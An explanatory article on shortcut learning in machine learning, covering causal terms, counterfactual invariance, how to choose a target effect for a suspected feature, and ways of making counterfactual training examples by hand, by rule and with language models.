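# Training models not to rely on shortcuts: counterfactual invariance and penalties on causal effects

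## Shortcuts, and the causal terms needed to describe them

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that a model relies on even though it predicts the label reliably only in data like the training set. An image classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass may learn to respond to the grass, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such failures. For example, one classifier detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from cues such as a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A random test set from the original hospitals would not expose the fault, because the token predicts pneumonia just as well there.

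Some remedies come from causal inference, the part of statistics that studies the effects of changing a variable rather than only observing it. The researcher names a suspected feature Z of the input X, asks how the output of the model f would change if only Z changed, and adds a penalty to training when that response is wrong. The right response depends on whether Z affects the label Y. A spurious feature is associated with Y but does not affect it.

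### How ordinary training comes to use a shortcut

The MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) dataset is a well-studied case. Each example pairs a premise with a second sentence, the hypothesis, and the label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for a given premise, and a quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction. A simple text classifier given only the hypothesis labelled about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. By the counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), 11,158 of the 14,671 training hypotheses with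 a negation word (76%) are labelled "contradiction", compared with 30% of the hypotheses without one.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the lowest average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This average doesn't depend on why a feature predicts the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained the language model BERT this way on MNLI and measured its accuracy in six groups, one for each label with and without negation. Average test accuracy was 82.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was 65.7%. Training accuracy didn't reveal this weakness, since it was 99.9% even in its worst group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, which is where a model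 that treats negation as a sign of contradiction would fail.

Low accuracy in one group is still indirect evidence of a shortcut. Only 1,992 of the 206,175 training pairs are neutral and contain negation, so a model could do badly on such pairs simply because it saw few examples. Settling the question requires changing the negation and observing the model's output.

Sometimes a model unsurprisingly uses a shortcut because it carries information that the model cannot get otherwise, which lowers the training loss. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied a more puzzling case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, where another feature already determines the label completely. Their artificial inputs had 300 components. One equalled the label, one was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the rest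 were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

The model relies on the shortcut because, among the many solutions that fit the training data perfectly, gradient training tends towards the one with the smallest weights that still classify every example with a fixed margin. Since the shortcut is numerically large, a small weight on it is enough to classify nine examples in ten correctly, and the model can fit the remaining tenth using chance patterns in the noise. Puli and colleagues proved that this combination has smaller weights than any solution that relies mainly on the reliable feature, provided that the shortcut fails on few enough examples and that the shortcut and the number of noise components are large enough.

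How quickly a network learns a feature also affects whether it relies on it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network trained on data where the label depends jointly on two input bits, so that neither is informative alone. A third bit agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third bit first, exponentially fast. Once it classifies these majority examples with a wide margin, learning slows and the true pattern stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 1 where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0 where it does not. The theorem assumes that the share of disagreeing examples shrinks towards zero as the input grows. For a constant share, they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true pattern but also keeps the shortcut.

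More data is therefore at best a partial fix for shortcuts. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a model learns a complicated feature only if it shortens the description of the labels enough to offset its own complexity. On this view, more examples can stop a model from relying on a trivial shortcut, but they can also lead it to learn a complicated cue that is equally unreliable.

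Recent language-model agents show the same weakness when choosing tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could search the web or run Python code. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual and half mathematical, and in one run every factual question began with a line imitating a web-index reference. On school mathematics problems, the trained agent then called the search tool in 40.1% of cases with the line present and in 0.9% of the same problems without it. Accuracy hardly differed (83.0% and 84.4%), so checking only the final answers would have missed the habit. Code-like cues on the mathematical questions had little effect on tool choice. The agent had made almost no progress on those questions, and Yang and colleagues infer that an agent learns to associate a cue with a tool only once it has learned to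 use the tool well. Their measurement is convincing because it compares the agent's behavior on each question with and without the cue.

### A badge that does nothing

An invented data set of 1,000 film reviews illustrates the causal terms. Of these reviews, 500 praise the film (A = 1) and 500 do not (A = 0). Some have a badge (Z = 1), which the website gives mostly to reviews that praise the film. Annotators read each finished review and label it positive (Y = 1) or not. They label as positive 80% of the reviews that praise the film and 20% of the others, whether or not the review has a badge.

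| Review | Badge | Number | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the film | yes | 450 | 360 |
| Praises the film | no | 50 | 40 |
| Does not praise it | yes | 50 | 10 |
| Does not praise it | no | 450 | 90 |

Of the 500 reviews with a badge, 370 (0.74) are positive, compared with 130 (0.26) of the 500 without one. The gap is 0.48, even though the badge has no causal effect.

A model that uses only the badge gets 740 of the 1,000 labels right, and one that recognises praise perfectly gets 800. The badge adds nothing if recognition is perfect, but a model early in training recognises praise poorly. Suppose its reading of the words is right 80% of the time, and it classifies a review that has a badge as not praising the film. The badge agrees with praise in 90% of the data, so the chance that the review does praise the film is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. Following the badge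 instead of the words therefore gives a lower loss. If another website gave the badge to 50 of the praising reviews and 450 of the others, the badge-only model would get 260 of 1,000 labels right.

### Graphs, interventions and potential outcomes

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. In the graph for the reviews, arrows run from praise to badge (A → Z) and from praise to label (A → Y). No arrow runs from badge to label, even though praise and badge are both part of the text X. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) explains that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out a direct influence instead of only allowing for it.

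An intervention sets a variable to a value regardless of what would normally determine it, and the do-operator denotes an intervention. P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) is the positive rate among reviews that happen to have the badge, which is 0.74. P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) is what the positive rate would be if someone put a badge on all 1,000 reviews. The annotators would then label 400 of the praising reviews and 100 of the others positive, a rate of 0.5, and they would assign the same labels if someone removed every badge. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) note that the number of storks may help predict the human birth rate, but a politician cannot raise the birth rate by adding storks.

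Potential outcomes apply the same idea to a single case. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else unchanged, and Y(z) is the label it would then have received. For a review that has a badge, X(1) is the review as it stands and X(0) is the same text with the badge deleted. Y(1) is the label the annotators gave, and Y(0) is the label they would have given without the badge. The feature effect, written τ, is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all reviews, which is zero here.

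Nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for one review, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. The model is easier to examine than the annotators because, once both versions of the text exist, anyone can run f on each and compare f(X(0)) with f(X(1)). Producing the second version is the hard part. Removing a badge takes one deletion, but Feder and colleagues give the harder example of turning a book review into a restaurant review while leaving everything else the same.

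### Where the association comes from

Confounding is association through a common cause. In the review data, praise is the common cause of the badge and the positive label. Feder and colleagues describe a medical example, in which a classifier reads patient records from several hospitals. The hospital influences both how often the disease occurs and how doctors write, so their phrasing predicts the diagnosis.

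Selection produces an association through the choice of which cases enter the data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be associated in the collection even if they are unrelated among all films.

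Selection could also have produced the review table. Suppose badges were assigned at random to 2,000 reviews, with 500 reviews for each combination of praise and badge. An archivist then keeps 450 from each combination where praise and badge match, and 50 from each where they don't. The 1,000 reviews kept have the same counts as the original table, and the same gap of 0.48. Because the counts are identical, we need information from outside the data to tell which process produced them.

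Determining the direction of causation between input and label also requires information from outside the data. In causal-direction data the input causes the label, as when annotators read a finished review and then judge it. In anti-causal data the label causes the input. In Schölkopf and colleagues' example of handwritten digits, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) suggests asking whether the input or the label existed first, and whether someone produced the other in response to it. The badge data are causal-direction by this rule. They would be anti-causal if Y were the author's own opinion of the film, which existed before the text and shaped it. Veitch and colleagues class MNLI as anti-causal because its writers composed each hypothesis to fit a label they already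 had.

In causal-direction data, there is no reason to expect P(Y | X), the rule by which annotators turn text into labels, to change when the mix of inputs does. In anti-causal data, the stable part is P(X | Y), the way labels give rise to text, and P(Y | X) generally changes when the label proportions change.

### Two routes to a training penalty

The direct way to train a model not to rely on Z is to change Z and compare the model's outputs. Given two versions of an input, X(z) and X(z′), training can penalise the difference |f(X(z)) − f(X(z′))|. This pushes the model towards counterfactual invariance, meaning that its output is the same for every value to which Z might be set. Yang and colleagues made the same comparison with their cue, but in testing rather than training. Using it in training requires believable second versions of the inputs.

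The other route does without them and penalises a statistical trace of dependence on Z. Veitch and colleagues showed that under certain causal graphs, an invariant model's outputs must be statistically independent of Z, either overall or among examples with the same label. A penalty can enforce that independence on ordinary data where Z is recorded. This approach relies more heavily on the graph, which determines the form of independence to enforce, and its result is weaker, since a model can satisfy the independence and still respond to Z. Learning the effect of Z on the label from observed data also requires assumptions, chiefly strong ignorability, which means that among cases with the same observed covariates, the value of Z is unrelated to the potential outcomes and every value is possible.

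Veitch and colleagues call their penalties "causal regularization", a name also used for methods that address different problems. Janzing's *Causal Regularization* (2019) keeps the shrinkage term of a regression even with unlimited data, to reduce the distortion from an unobserved common cause of inputs and target. *Causal Regularization* (2022) trades accuracy on the observed data against a guarantee for shifted data, and *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to linear prediction from any two differing environments. *Causal Regularization* (2017) favours input variables that are probably causes of the label, and *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) penalises reliance on variables outside an algorithmically inferred causal graph. None of these methods starts from one suspected feature and the model's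 response to a change in it. The "causal effect" regularisation that *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) lists separately is closer to the penalties of Veitch and colleagues. It penalises a feature's weight more heavily the smaller that feature's estimated effect on the label.

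## Choosing the target: no influence, or the influence the feature really has

A penalty on a model's response to Z needs a target, which is the response that incurs no penalty. The badge in the review data doesn't affect the label, so the target there is no response. But "no response" has several precise meanings, and it may be the wrong target for a feature that does affect the label.

### What "no influence" can mean

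The most lenient target is a learned effect of zero, where the learned effect is the average change in the model's output when the feature Z changes and all else stays fixed. If Z is either absent (0) or present (1), the target is E[f(X(1)) − f(X(0))] = 0, where E denotes the average over inputs. A model can meet this target even if Z changes its output on individual inputs, because increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others.

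A stricter target is that the outputs have the same distribution under every setting of Z. Suppose a model scores every review 0.5 when none has a badge, but scores half of them 0.9 and half 0.1 when all have one. The average score is 0.5 either way, so the learned effect is zero, but the distributions differ. Veitch and colleagues write this condition as P(f(X) | do(Z = z)) = P(f(X) | do(Z = z′)) for all z and z′.

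The strictest target is counterfactual invariance, which requires f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except on a set of inputs with total probability zero. It is stricter than equality of distributions because it requires the output to be the same for both versions of each input, not just the overall mix of outputs to be the same.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives a small example that shows how much these targets can differ. Z and U are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and Y = Z XOR U, so Y is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match.

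| U | Y if Z = 0 | Y if Z = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Y is 1 half the time whichever value Z takes, so the average effect is zero and the two distributions of Y are identical. Yet changing Z flips every individual outcome. A review classifier would behave this way if it answered "positive" whenever a review had either a badge or an even word count, but not both.

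When the output is either 0 or 1, the learned effect is the share of inputs on which adding the feature turns a 0 into a 1, minus the share on which it turns a 1 into a 0. The learned effect is zero whenever these shares are equal. Equality of distributions also requires only that the shares be equal, because the average of a 0/1 output determines its whole distribution. Counterfactual invariance requires both shares to be zero.

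Comparing inputs within groups gives targets of intermediate strength. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) uses one for chest X-rays. Among patients who share the same other features, the average prediction must not depend on the value a sensitive attribute is set to. In the coin example, grouping by U would expose the flips, but grouping by anything unrelated to U would not. Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a model, equality of distributions within groups becomes full invariance when each group contains a single input.

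### The case for matching the real effect

The alternative target is a learned effect equal to the feature effect, E[f(X(1)) − f(X(0))] = τ, where f gives the probability of a positive label. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, argue for it with two film reviews that contain the rating "8/10". One review is plainly negative overall, so the rating can mislead a classifier. The other is ambiguously worded, so the rating is useful evidence of the reviewer's opinion. A model that ignored ratings would not be misled by the first review, but its prediction for the second would be worse.

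They also make a more general argument about the ideal model, which gives the true probability of the label for every text. That model's learned effect is τ by definition, so a target of τ never rules it out, while a target of zero rules it out whenever τ is not zero.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) argue in *Causal Effect Regularization* that methods that sort features into spurious and genuine ones impose the wrong invariance whenever they sort one incorrectly. They instead penalise each feature according to its estimated effect. In a simplified linear setting, they proved that this selects the right classifier as long as the estimates rank the features correctly, even if their values are wrong.

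Even when nobody can estimate τ well, experts may still know something about it. *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting body mass index from data in which everyone with a high calorie intake is also a fit, frequent runner. A network may learn from this data that eating more lowers body mass. An expert who knows only that eating more raises it can supply that direction as the target. The method also accepts a zero effect or a curve of known shape.

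Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why so many features in language resist a target of zero. They use two quantities from the theory of causation. For a feature that is present (Z = 1) or absent (Z = 0) and a label y:

- The probability of necessity is P(Y(0) ≠ y | Z = 1, Y = y), the chance that removing the feature would change the label of an example that has both.
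- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y(1) = y | Z = 0, Y ≠ y), the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither.

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because deleting it from a contradictory sentence tends to remove the contradiction, but adding it to an arbitrary sentence does not reliably create one. Joshi and colleagues call every feature that is not fully sufficient "spurious", which is broader than the meaning used here because it includes features that affect the label.

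Their experiments show that removing a necessary feature can reduce accuracy. On MNLI, the inference dataset described earlier, they took a language model's internal representation and repeatedly removed the directions that encoded word overlap between the two sentences. By the time the overlap was hard to detect, accuracy on the most affected group had dropped sharply. Doing the same for "!!", a mark they had added mostly to neutral examples, made no significant difference. Erasing a feature from the representation is cruder than penalising its effect on the output, since the erased directions may carry other information. Still, the results fit the claim that the model needed the overlap but not the punctuation.

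These arguments count against a blanket target of zero, but they don't fully support a single τ. In the two-review example, the right response to "8/10" differs between the texts. Suppose half of all reviews are plain and half are ambiguous, and the rating raises the true probability of a positive label by 0 in plain reviews and by 0.4 in ambiguous ones. Then τ, the average effect, is 0.2. The ideal model meets this target, but so does a model that reverses the two responses, with 0.4 on plain reviews and 0 on ambiguous ones.

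Comparing every pair with the same number doesn't solve the problem. Bansal and Sharma propose a penalty of (f(X(1)) − f(X(0)) − τ)² for each pair. In this example, the ideal model would receive a penalty of 0.04 on every pair, while a model whose output changed by 0.2 for every rating would receive none.

### Aiming for zero when the feature matters

Sometimes a model should not use a feature even though the feature predicts and affects the label. Fairness is the clearest reason. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The paper requires the outputs for such a pair to differ by no more than a small tolerance. Requiring only an average difference of zero would be too weak, because unfairly high scores in some contexts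 could offset unfairly low ones in others.

Even the requirement of equal outputs has exceptions. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", of which only the first is a common insult. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing equal outputs on them can harm the more vulnerable group. As a rough safeguard, they tried applying their penalty only to comments that people had labelled non-toxic, where they expected fewer asymmetric pairs.

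Biased labels are another reason to prefer a target of zero. In principle τ is the effect on the true label, but the data contain only the label that annotators recorded. Bansal and Sharma estimated how much individual words raise the chance of a "toxic" label in a set of online comments. The estimates were about 22 percentage points for "gay", 15 for "racist", 13 for "black" and close to zero for "guys". Bansal and Sharma regard the figures for "gay" and "black" as possible signs of annotator bias, and a model trained to match those figures would reproduce any bias in them. The use of "gay" as an insult may explain part of its figure, so the estimates alone don't establish how much is bias.

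A feature's effect may also change after training. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that an association produced by a direct effect on the label does harm only under extreme shifts, where the meaning of the feature changes. Such a shift is hard to imagine for a word like "amazing", but easier for a badge, since the website that awards it can change the rules. If such a change is likely, a target of zero gives up some accuracy now to avoid matching an effect that will soon be out of date.

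Bansal and Sharma also allow a target of zero. In their experiments, average group accuracy was slightly higher with matching on the toxicity data and higher with a target of zero on film reviews.

### A negation word, a hospital and the length of an answer

Negation is a hard case because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Eisenstein analyses sentences such as "the pizza is delicious", where replacing "is" with "isn't" would reverse the sentiment. If negation and favourable adjectives are each equally common in positive and negative sentences, neither predicts the label by itself, even though changing either one always flips the label.

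The feature effect of negation in these balanced sentences is zero, because negation turns as many positive sentences negative as negative sentences positive. Matching τ is therefore the same as aiming for a zero average effect. This target is almost useless, since a model that understands negation and a model that ignores it both meet it. Counterfactual invariance is worse, because it rules out the model that understands negation.

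MNLI has the same difficulty. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts the premise only because of "not". In another of their examples, the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked that something "will not work", which contradicts the premise with or without "not". Only a target that varies with the context can handle both examples, which in practice means giving each counterfactual example its own label. They suggest training models to match a feature's necessity and sufficiency, but point out that measuring these requires people to read the altered examples.

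When Z is a patient's hospital, it is hard to define what changing Z means. For the pneumonia classifier described earlier, it could mean deleting the metal token from the scan, recreating the image as another hospital's scanner would have produced it, or sending the patient to another hospital for treatment. The token and the scanner don't affect whether the patient has pneumonia, so counterfactual invariance is the right target for the first two changes. If the label were survival instead, treatment at another hospital could change it, and a model that ignored the hospital might miss a real difference in care.

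Kancheti and colleagues separate direct effects from total effects, which include whatever passes through other variables. In their example, owning a dog lowers body mass only by making people walk more, so its total effect is negative but its direct effect, with walking held fixed, is zero. Similarly, a hospital may affect survival only through the treatment it gives. If treatment is also an input to the model and is held fixed, the hospital's direct effect is zero, and using its total effect as the target would count the effect of treatment twice.

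Invariance to the scanner may also be hard to achieve, because a scanner can affect every pixel. Fawkes and Evans prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can depend only on inputs that Z does not affect. If Z affects every input, the function must be constant and can't predict anything. The exceptions have a special structure. In one of Fawkes and Evans's examples, changing Z adds exactly 2 to a whole number, which doesn't change whether the number is even. Similarly, if a scanner only brightened the image evenly, the differences between neighbouring pixels would not change.

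Doctors treat individuals, so the average response is a poor guide. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 16 versions of each patient's chest X-ray, with different ages and sexes. They didn't vary the hospital, but their measures would apply to it. An ordinary classifier, tested on data from a different source than its training set, made a different decision on the altered image than on the original 14.3% of the time. Flips in opposite directions could cancel out in an average. Some of these flips may reflect flaws in the generated images, because the method depends on the generator changing nothing else of medical relevance.

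Reward models learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, and people often prefer longer answers. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously mistake length for quality, which would argue for a target of zero influence. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinical answers and found that the preferred ones were systematically longer, although their length did not necessarily reflect greater safety. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that thorough explanations tend to be longer and that users sometimes ask for detail, so true preferences may not be independent of length.

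Much of this disagreement comes from treating length as one feature. Nobody can lengthen an answer while keeping everything else the same, because the extra words add either content or padding. The reward should reflect the value of useful detail and give no credit for padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites tests of two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

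Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore use a narrower target, which is that length alone should not change the reward when the answer's correctness stays the same. They had a language model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the expanded solutions. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, had the opposite fault and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

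### What to settle before choosing

The association between Z and Y can't determine the target. In Eisenstein's sentences, the word "pizza" can predict the sentiment without affecting it, while negation can change the sentiment even when the two are uncorrelated. Someone who knows the task has to specify what changing Z involves. They then have to judge whether and in which contexts that change alters the correct label, and whether the same will be true where people use the model.

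| What is known about Z | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| Changing it never changes the correct label | Counterfactual invariance |
| It affects the recorded label, but using it would be unfair, would copy annotators' bias or would soon be out of date | Counterfactual invariance, except on pairs that should have different labels |
| It changes the probability of the correct label by a similar amount in every context, and will continue to | A learned effect equal to τ |
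| Its effect varies in size or direction with the context | A separate effect for each kind of context, or a label for each counterfactual example |

A single average also depends on the mix of inputs. In the example with ratings, τ is 0.2 when half the reviews are ambiguous. If only a tenth were ambiguous, τ would be 0.04, even though the rating would mean the same in each kind of review. A model trained to match the old average would then respond too strongly to the rating overall.

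An average effect also doesn't limit how many individual outputs change. If a classifier's outputs are 0 or 1 and its learned average effect is 0.1, adding the feature may change 10% of the outputs, all from 0 to 1. It could also change every output, with 55% going from 0 to 1 and 45% from 1 to 0.

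## Making counterfactual examples by hand, by rule and by language model

Comparing a model's outputs before and after a change in Z requires a second version of each input. People, simple programs and language models can produce these versions at very different costs, and all three tend to change more of the input than intended.

### Two kinds of edit

A label-preserving edit changes the suspected feature Z but keeps the label, producing a counterfactual example X(z). Examples include deleting the badge from a film review and, from Feder and colleagues, rewriting a patient record as a different hospital would have written it for the same diagnosis. A label-flipping edit changes the content that determines the label and leaves everything else, including Z, unchanged. Much of the literature also calls the result of this second edit "counterfactual", but "flipped revision" avoids confusion.

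Either kind of edit can break the association between the badge and the label. If each of the 1,000 reviews gets a second version with the badge switched and the label unchanged, 1,000 texts have a badge, and 370 + 130 = 500 of them are positive. If an editor instead rewrites each review to fit the opposite label and leaves the badge unchanged, the 500 reviews with a badge become 1,000 texts, and again 370 + 130 = 500 are positive.

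Label-preserving edits train a model to keep its output steady when Z changes, and they supply the counterfactual pairs for a penalty on |f(X(z)) − f(X(z′))|. However, someone must identify Z in advance. Label-flipping edits train a model to change its output when the relevant content changes. They don't require anyone to identify Z, because whatever the editor leaves unchanged appears with both labels. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, say that label-preserving edits prevent over-sensitivity and label-flipping edits reduce under-sensitivity.

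### Crowd workers, word lists and image tools

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to write flipped revisions of film reviews. Each revision had to fit the opposite label, stay coherent and change nothing unnecessary. Workers replaced adjectives, added sarcastic quotation marks and turned "3 stars out of 10" into "8 stars out of 10". They also revised examples from SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference), a dataset similar to MNLI but with image captions as premises. A revision took four or five minutes and cost $0.65, and the study cost $10,778 in total. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revised reviews and discarded about 9% of the inference data.

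A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80.0% of the original test reviews right but only 51.0% of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. Adding the revisions to its training data raised these figures to 83.7% and 87.3%. Training on the same total number of reviews, all of them original, gave 85.1% and 54.3%, so the gain on revised reviews didn't come from having more data. The revisions also improved accuracy on Yelp reviews, to 87.6% from 81.8%. "Horror" had counted as negative and "romantic" as positive, but editors had no reason to change either word, so neither predicted the label once the revisions were added.

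Rules can produce counterfactual examples with almost no effort per example. The simplest rule swaps words from a list, such as "he" and "she". Kaushik and colleagues note that an early program of this kind left first names unchanged, so a sentence about John could end up calling him "she". Languages such as Spanish and Hebrew also require changes to other words to keep the grammar consistent. A template avoids these clashes by keeping the whole sentence the same except for one slot, as in "Some people are ..." from Garg and colleagues' toxicity example. The resulting pairs differ only in that slot, but they are plainer than most of the text a model will process.

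Rules can also generate examples with the opposite label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced words such as "boring" with antonyms and reversed the label. To find words that determine the label, their program looked for nearly identical sentences with opposite labels, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book", and chose the words that differed. Human annotators agreed with 27 of the 32 words it chose from film reviews.

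| Revisions added to the training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on crowd-revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Antonym swaps, words chosen by program | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Antonym swaps, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Written by crowd workers | 81.8% | 86.9% |

The lower accuracy on original reviews is more likely due to faulty swaps, because the program replaces every listed word and reverses the label without checking that the new text matches the new label. Wang and Culotta instead attribute it to reduced reliance on associations that still hold in those reviews, but the crowd-written revisions also broke such associations without lowering accuracy.

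For images, the equivalent of a word swap is to paint over an object, replace the background or adjust the brightness. This is easy when Z occupies a known region, like the metal token in the X-ray scans described earlier, but a smudge left where the token was can become a new cue. Changing a feature that affects the whole picture, such as a patient's age, requires an image generator like the one Ibrahim and colleagues used, which carries the same risk of unwanted changes.

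### A pipeline with a language model as editor

Language models can cheaply make edits that no word list covers. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each, or about a tenth of a cent per rewrite, compared with 65 cents for a crowd worker's revision.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, built a complete pipeline for SNLI. It flips an example's label by changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis, which contains the giveaway phrases, fixed.

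1. A program scores each two-word phrase w for each label l by log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w)/P(l)). The score is high for phrases that are both fairly common and strongly tied to one label. "Nobody is" comes top for contradiction, because it occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always with that label. Taking the logarithm of the count stops very common phrases such as "in the" from dominating the list.
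2. The program samples 14,631 training examples that contain high-scoring phrases.
3. The language model GPT-5 mini edits each premise as little as possible so that a new label fits. Entailment becomes contradiction and the reverse, and neutral examples are split evenly between the two. In one case, two boys now jump on a trampoline inside, which contradicts the hypothesis "The boys are outside".
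4. GPT-5 mini and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, act as judges. Each checks that the edit is small, the label is right and the sentence sounds natural. Only revisions that both accept go into the data.
5. A small classifier already trained on SNLI trains for three more rounds. Each round uses the 14,631 originals, their 14,631 revisions and a fresh random sample of 29,262 ordinary SNLI examples.

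The ordinary examples in the last step are meant to stop the classifier from forgetting what it had learned. To measure their effect, Román Jaimes also trained a version without them. The test used 468 new pairs made the same way, and the strictest score counts a pair only if the model labels both members correctly.

| Training | Original SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on pairs | Both members correct |
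|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Further training on pairs alone | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Further training on pairs and fresh SNLI samples | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The fresh samples recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on pairs. But the same editor and judges produced both the training pairs and the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to that editor and those judges. One of the judges was also the model that wrote the revisions.

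### Evidence that flipped revisions can disappoint

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether crowd workers' revisions are worth their price in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained the language model RoBERTa on 8,300 examples from Kaustik and colleagues' inference data, 1,700 of them originals and the rest revisions, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The revisions gave no advantage on MNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources. Adding the revisions worked better than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but adding any similar number of new examples would also have helped.

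The revisions also made one shortcut worse. A standard test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. The model trained with revisions did worse on this test than either of the others. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction. Word counts from Kaushik and colleagues fit this explanation, since "no" was among the ten words that workers inserted most often when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

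Small edits also add little variety. The augmented data contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data.

Joshi and He studied this lack of variety by sorting the edits into types, such as inserting words or changing a number. A model trained on 700 originals and 700 revisions made only by insertion scored 79% on new insertions but 55% on edits that changed a negation, where a model trained on 1,400 ordinary examples scored 69%. Adding more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples improved accuracy on MNLI. The loss of accuracy on other types of edit largely disappeared when revisions made up only a tenth of 7,000 examples, which is another reason to mix in ordinary data.

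These results come from experiments that added label-flipping revisions to ordinary training. The experiments didn't test label-preserving pairs or penalties, though a penalty is also limited to the changes in its pairs.

### The linear argument

Joshi and He explain the pattern with a linear model. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has relevant features R, whose link to the label is stable, and spurious features Z, whose link to the label may change. Given the label, R is normally distributed around Yμ_R and Z around Yμ_Z, with independent noise of variance 1. The vectors μ_R and μ_Z both have length 1.

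We write μ for the two mean vectors together, so ‖μ‖² = 2. Least squares with unlimited data gives the weights w = Cov(X, X)⁻¹ Cov(X, Y). Here Cov(X, Y) = μ and Cov(X, X) = I + μμᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Since (I + μμᵀ)μ = (1 + ‖μ‖²)μ = 3μ, the solution is w = μ/3. The model relies on Z exactly as much as on R because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

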